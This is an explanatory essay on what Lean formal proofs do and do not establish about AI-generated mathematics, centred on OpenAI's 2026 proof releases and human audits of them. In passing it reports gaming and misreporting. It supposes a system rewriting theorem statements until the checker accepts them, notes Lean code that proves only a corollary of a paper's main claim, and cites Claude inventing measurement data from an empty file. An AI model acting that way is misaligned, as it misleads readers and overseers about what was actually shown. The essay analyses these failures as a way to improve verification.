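Suppose someone wants to state Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. By mistake, they add the condition that the number itself is prime. The theorem now has a short proof:

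1. Since n is even, 2 divides n.
2. Since n is prime, its only divisors are 1 and n, so n = 2.
3. But n is greater than 2, which is a contradiction.
4. Anything follows from a contradiction, so n is the sum of two primes.

The last step is ordinary logic. If P is true, "P or Q" is true for any Q. If P is also false, Q must be true. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because no number meets the theorem's conditions and so none can be a counterexample. A reader can guard against such empty theorems by looking for one example that meets all the conditions. This may take some work in a research paper, where the contradiction may be spread over several definitions.

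The second example depends on a convention. In Lean, subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another must give a natural number, so 3 − 5 is 0. Suppose someone claims that n² is at least 10n for every natural number n. This is false, since 5² is 25 and 10 × 5 is 50. But if they write the claim as

n² − 10n ≥ 0,

Lean evaluates 25 − 50 as 0, and the statement is true for every n because no natural number is below 0. The same convention can make a true statement false. The rule (a − b) + b = a fails when a is 3 and b is 5, because the left side is then 5. The author can avoid both problems by using integers, which include negative numbers.

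Experienced users look for such mistakes. In January, Lean users discussed a claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026). Tomas Skrivan found that the claim relied on a formal version of the problem from a repository that he remembered as mostly AI-generated and full of issues. He thought this version was wrong.

The strength of an accepted proof as evidence depends on how often a false theorem passes because it was badly translated. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of a system's claims are true and that Lean accepts proofs of 80% of the true ones. If 4% of the false ones also pass through mistranslation, the likelihood ratio is 20 and an accepted claim is 95% likely to be true. If a specialist reads the statements and catches three-quarters of the bad translations, that probability rises to 99%. But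 if the system is allowed to rewrite the statement as well as the proof until Lean accepts them, far more false claims could pass. If 40% of them did, an accepted claim would be only 67% likely to be true.

Even when the formal statement faithfully expresses the intended theorem, the written proof may be wrong. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean may replace a faulty step with a sound one, or find another route to the same theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, whose Lean version does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof establishes the theorem it states, but it does not show that the written argument is correct.

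Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. By their measure of difficulty, the task is harder than any computational problem, including deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No general method can therefore always translate such prose faithfully, but a specialist can still check one short statement whose meaning they know.

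### The 372 results of October 2026

OpenAI's release of 6 October tested this on a large scale. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed it four days later. The release contained 722 papers on 372 open problems, and OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. By OpenAI's account, the papers solve 63% of the problems completely and special cases of another 27%. The company also disclosed how many problems it had tried, which is usually missing from such announcements. It had tried about 4,000, so the success rate was about 9%.

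About 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof. Nobody outside OpenAI had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The company had already withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error led to all three withdrawals. It invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof, which is weak evidence that Lean catches such errors. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so a single error would probably have turned up among them even if Lean made no difference.

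By 12 November the number of withdrawn papers was still three, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The post argues that AI-written Lean code can be an important signal, but only after some tests, which nobody had yet run systematically on this release.

One problem, easy to see on inspection, is that a paper's Lean code may not state its main theorem. This is true for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, according to a passage from the post quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026). For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Although OpenAI never claimed otherwise, a reader who took the presence of Lean code as proof of the main result would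 be wrong about 13% of the time.

In other cases, the formal statement helps a great deal. One 199-page paper proves that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room to rig it. A number theorist can check those nine lines far more quickly than the 199 pages. When a theorem needs new definitions, the reader has to check those too, because a mistake in a definition can change what the theorem means.

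The papers also rely on one another. The release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. That proof uses two other new results from the release, which outsiders had not confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. A formal proof of the theorem would have to include proofs of both results or list them as assumptions.

### A human audit of ten earlier results

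People have looked more closely at a smaller set of results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the 249-page release included a Lean proof for each of its ten results.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 reports on individual chapters, one to three for each result. They found no confirmed, substantive error in any main result that had survived further checking. But they caution that the reports differ in depth, that 18 documents do not mean 18 independent reviewers, and that nobody has reconstructed all ten proofs. A report on the first chapter, for instance, recalculated a central constant but did not rederive every estimate.

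The largest gap is in Chapter 8, on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which limits the volume of certain convex shapes. One reviewer asked for minor revisions and another for major ones, because several steps in the analysis were too compressed to verify. Neither found an error. Since Lean accepted a formal proof of the result, a hole in the written argument wouldn't make the theorem false, provided the formal statement matches the intended one, but readers would still lack a complete proof they can follow.

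Reviewers' objections need checking too. An early audit reported that a formula in Chapter 6, on quantum information, had its condition the wrong way round. The formula used the probability of failure, which the paper marked with a bar over a symbol. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the symbol now stood for the probability of success. The objection was correct for the altered formula, and Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew it after checking the original page.

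They describe confidence as building in layers: an AI system generates the proof, a proof assistant checks it, people reconstruct the argument, other researchers use it, and a public record lets everyone correct mistakes. Later papers have already made some use of the argument.

| OpenAI's result | Later work | What the later work supports |
|---|---|---|
| A group that finite permutations cannot approximate | Two papers used the same mechanism to construct new examples | The mechanism works for other researchers, though neither paper checks OpenAI's proof line by line |
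| An infinite family of counterexamples to Connes's rigidity conjecture | Another mathematician found a pair of counterexamples independently | The conjecture is false, but this doesn't confirm the infinite family |
| Even a rough solution to the closest vector problem is hard to compute | A later paper proved a stronger result | OpenAI's result follows if the later proof is right and the definitions match |
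| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | A later paper described the shapes that reach the limit | A related result, which doesn't check OpenAI's proof |

The second and fourth of these later papers used GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. They are separate pieces of research, but different models often make the same mistakes, so these two papers add less evidence than purely human work would.

The audit has limits as evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki organised the review project, contributed to it, and used generative AI to help write the article. Nobody planted errors in the chapters to see how many the reviewers would catch. For the ten main theorems, the Lean proofs are probably stronger evidence than the reviewers' failure to find errors. The reviewers are most useful for what Lean can't do, such as judging what the statements mean, how much of the written argument is sound, and who deserves credit.

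### A counterexample that anyone can check

Some results need neither a referee nor a proof assistant. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that take a list of numbers and return another list of the same length, using only polynomials. For example, take

F(x, y) = (x + y², y).

To measure how a map stretches space near each point, mathematicians arrange its derivatives in a square table and calculate a number called the determinant. In this example, the determinant is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1 for all x and y. The conjecture is that whenever a polynomial map's determinant is a constant other than zero, another polynomial map can undo the first map. Here, the map that takes (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes the original.

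By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. To check such a counterexample, a reader confirms that the map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant and that two different points give the same output. The map then has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one output back to two points. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), called the counterexample extremely quick to verify, although a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

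The prose around such a formula hardly matters, and neither does the record of the system that produced it. But few results are this easy to check. Only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release are counterexamples, and even a counterexample can need a long proof. For example, it takes a good deal of theory to write down the groups that refute Connes's conjecture, and then one has to prove that they have the required properties.

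### How much should mathematicians rely on formal proofs?

Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers, would rely on AI-written theorems only if they came with formal proofs. He imagines a system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. He would not use it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the wrong one and might still miss it. He would happily use a system that wrote ten papers a year with formal proofs, as long as he could read the formal statements well enough to know they matched what he wanted.

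Kontorovich admits that mathematicians already use a published literature that contains errors. But he argues that they can judge a human paper's reliability from its exposition and its handling of awkward cases, whereas 100 papers from one AI system would all look alike. The First Proof results support this, but he goes too far in saying that any error rate above zero makes a tool unusable. If 1% of the papers were wrong, a theorem that depended on ten of them would have about a 90% chance that all ten were correct. That is too low to base further proofs on, but high enough to help decide what to read next. Kontorovich discloses that he sits on an advisory board of the organisation that develops Lean.

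In September 2025 he could not even state most theorems that interested him in Lean, because the library lacked the definitions, and he worried that formal mathematics would never catch up. Thirteen months later, OpenAI released complete Lean proofs for more than 150 results in a day. Writing formal proofs is becoming easier, so more of the remaining work is checking the statements.

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, describes a different limit in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes claims that Lean has verified, but says this is basically an appeal to authority, and he doesn't consider that he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. Most mathematicians accept many theorems on trust, and Lean is an unusually good authority because anyone can rerun the check. But Friedman is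 right if he means that Lean's verification doesn't show him why a theorem is true, which for many mathematicians is the point of a proof.

A proof assistant also doesn't check whether an idea is new, so it would accept a copied proof as readily as an original one. The audit's reviewers were satisfied with the mathematics of Chapter 5, on the complexity of the permanent function, but questioned its claims to originality because its general methods were well established. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* takes responsibility for the proofs' correctness and argues that naming human authors for a proof generated entirely by AI would be misleading. That is an honest description of who did the work, but someone who knows the literature still has to find out whose earlier ideas the system used.

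Somebody also has to choose which statement to prove. A proof assistant checks a dull special case as strictly as a famous conjecture, and the Lean code for Lech's conjecture shows how easily a reader could confuse the two.

### Why this does not work for experiments

A formal proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. In pure mathematics, the assumptions are mostly definitions and axioms, which people can choose. An empirical paper also depends on facts about the world, and these can enter a formal proof only as further assumptions.

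Lean could prove that the 2,400 machine readings Claude invented from an empty file average 3.50 mm/s. The proof would be just as valid if the readings were real, because no rule in Lean's kernel distinguishes invented readings from real ones.

Theoretical science has a similar problem with its models. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that certain equations can break down, but experiments have to determine whether water obeys those equations under the same conditions. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that physicists also have to examine a model's assumptions and approximations, and that the evidence and the proposed mechanism matter even more in biology.

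Proof assistants can still help with the mathematical parts of a scientific paper. They could check the algebra in a derivation like the one in Hsu's paper on quantum mechanics, or prove that a statistical method works under stated conditions. But Oppenheim's objection was that Hsu's criterion tests for the wrong property, and a formal proof of that criterion would have had the same fault.
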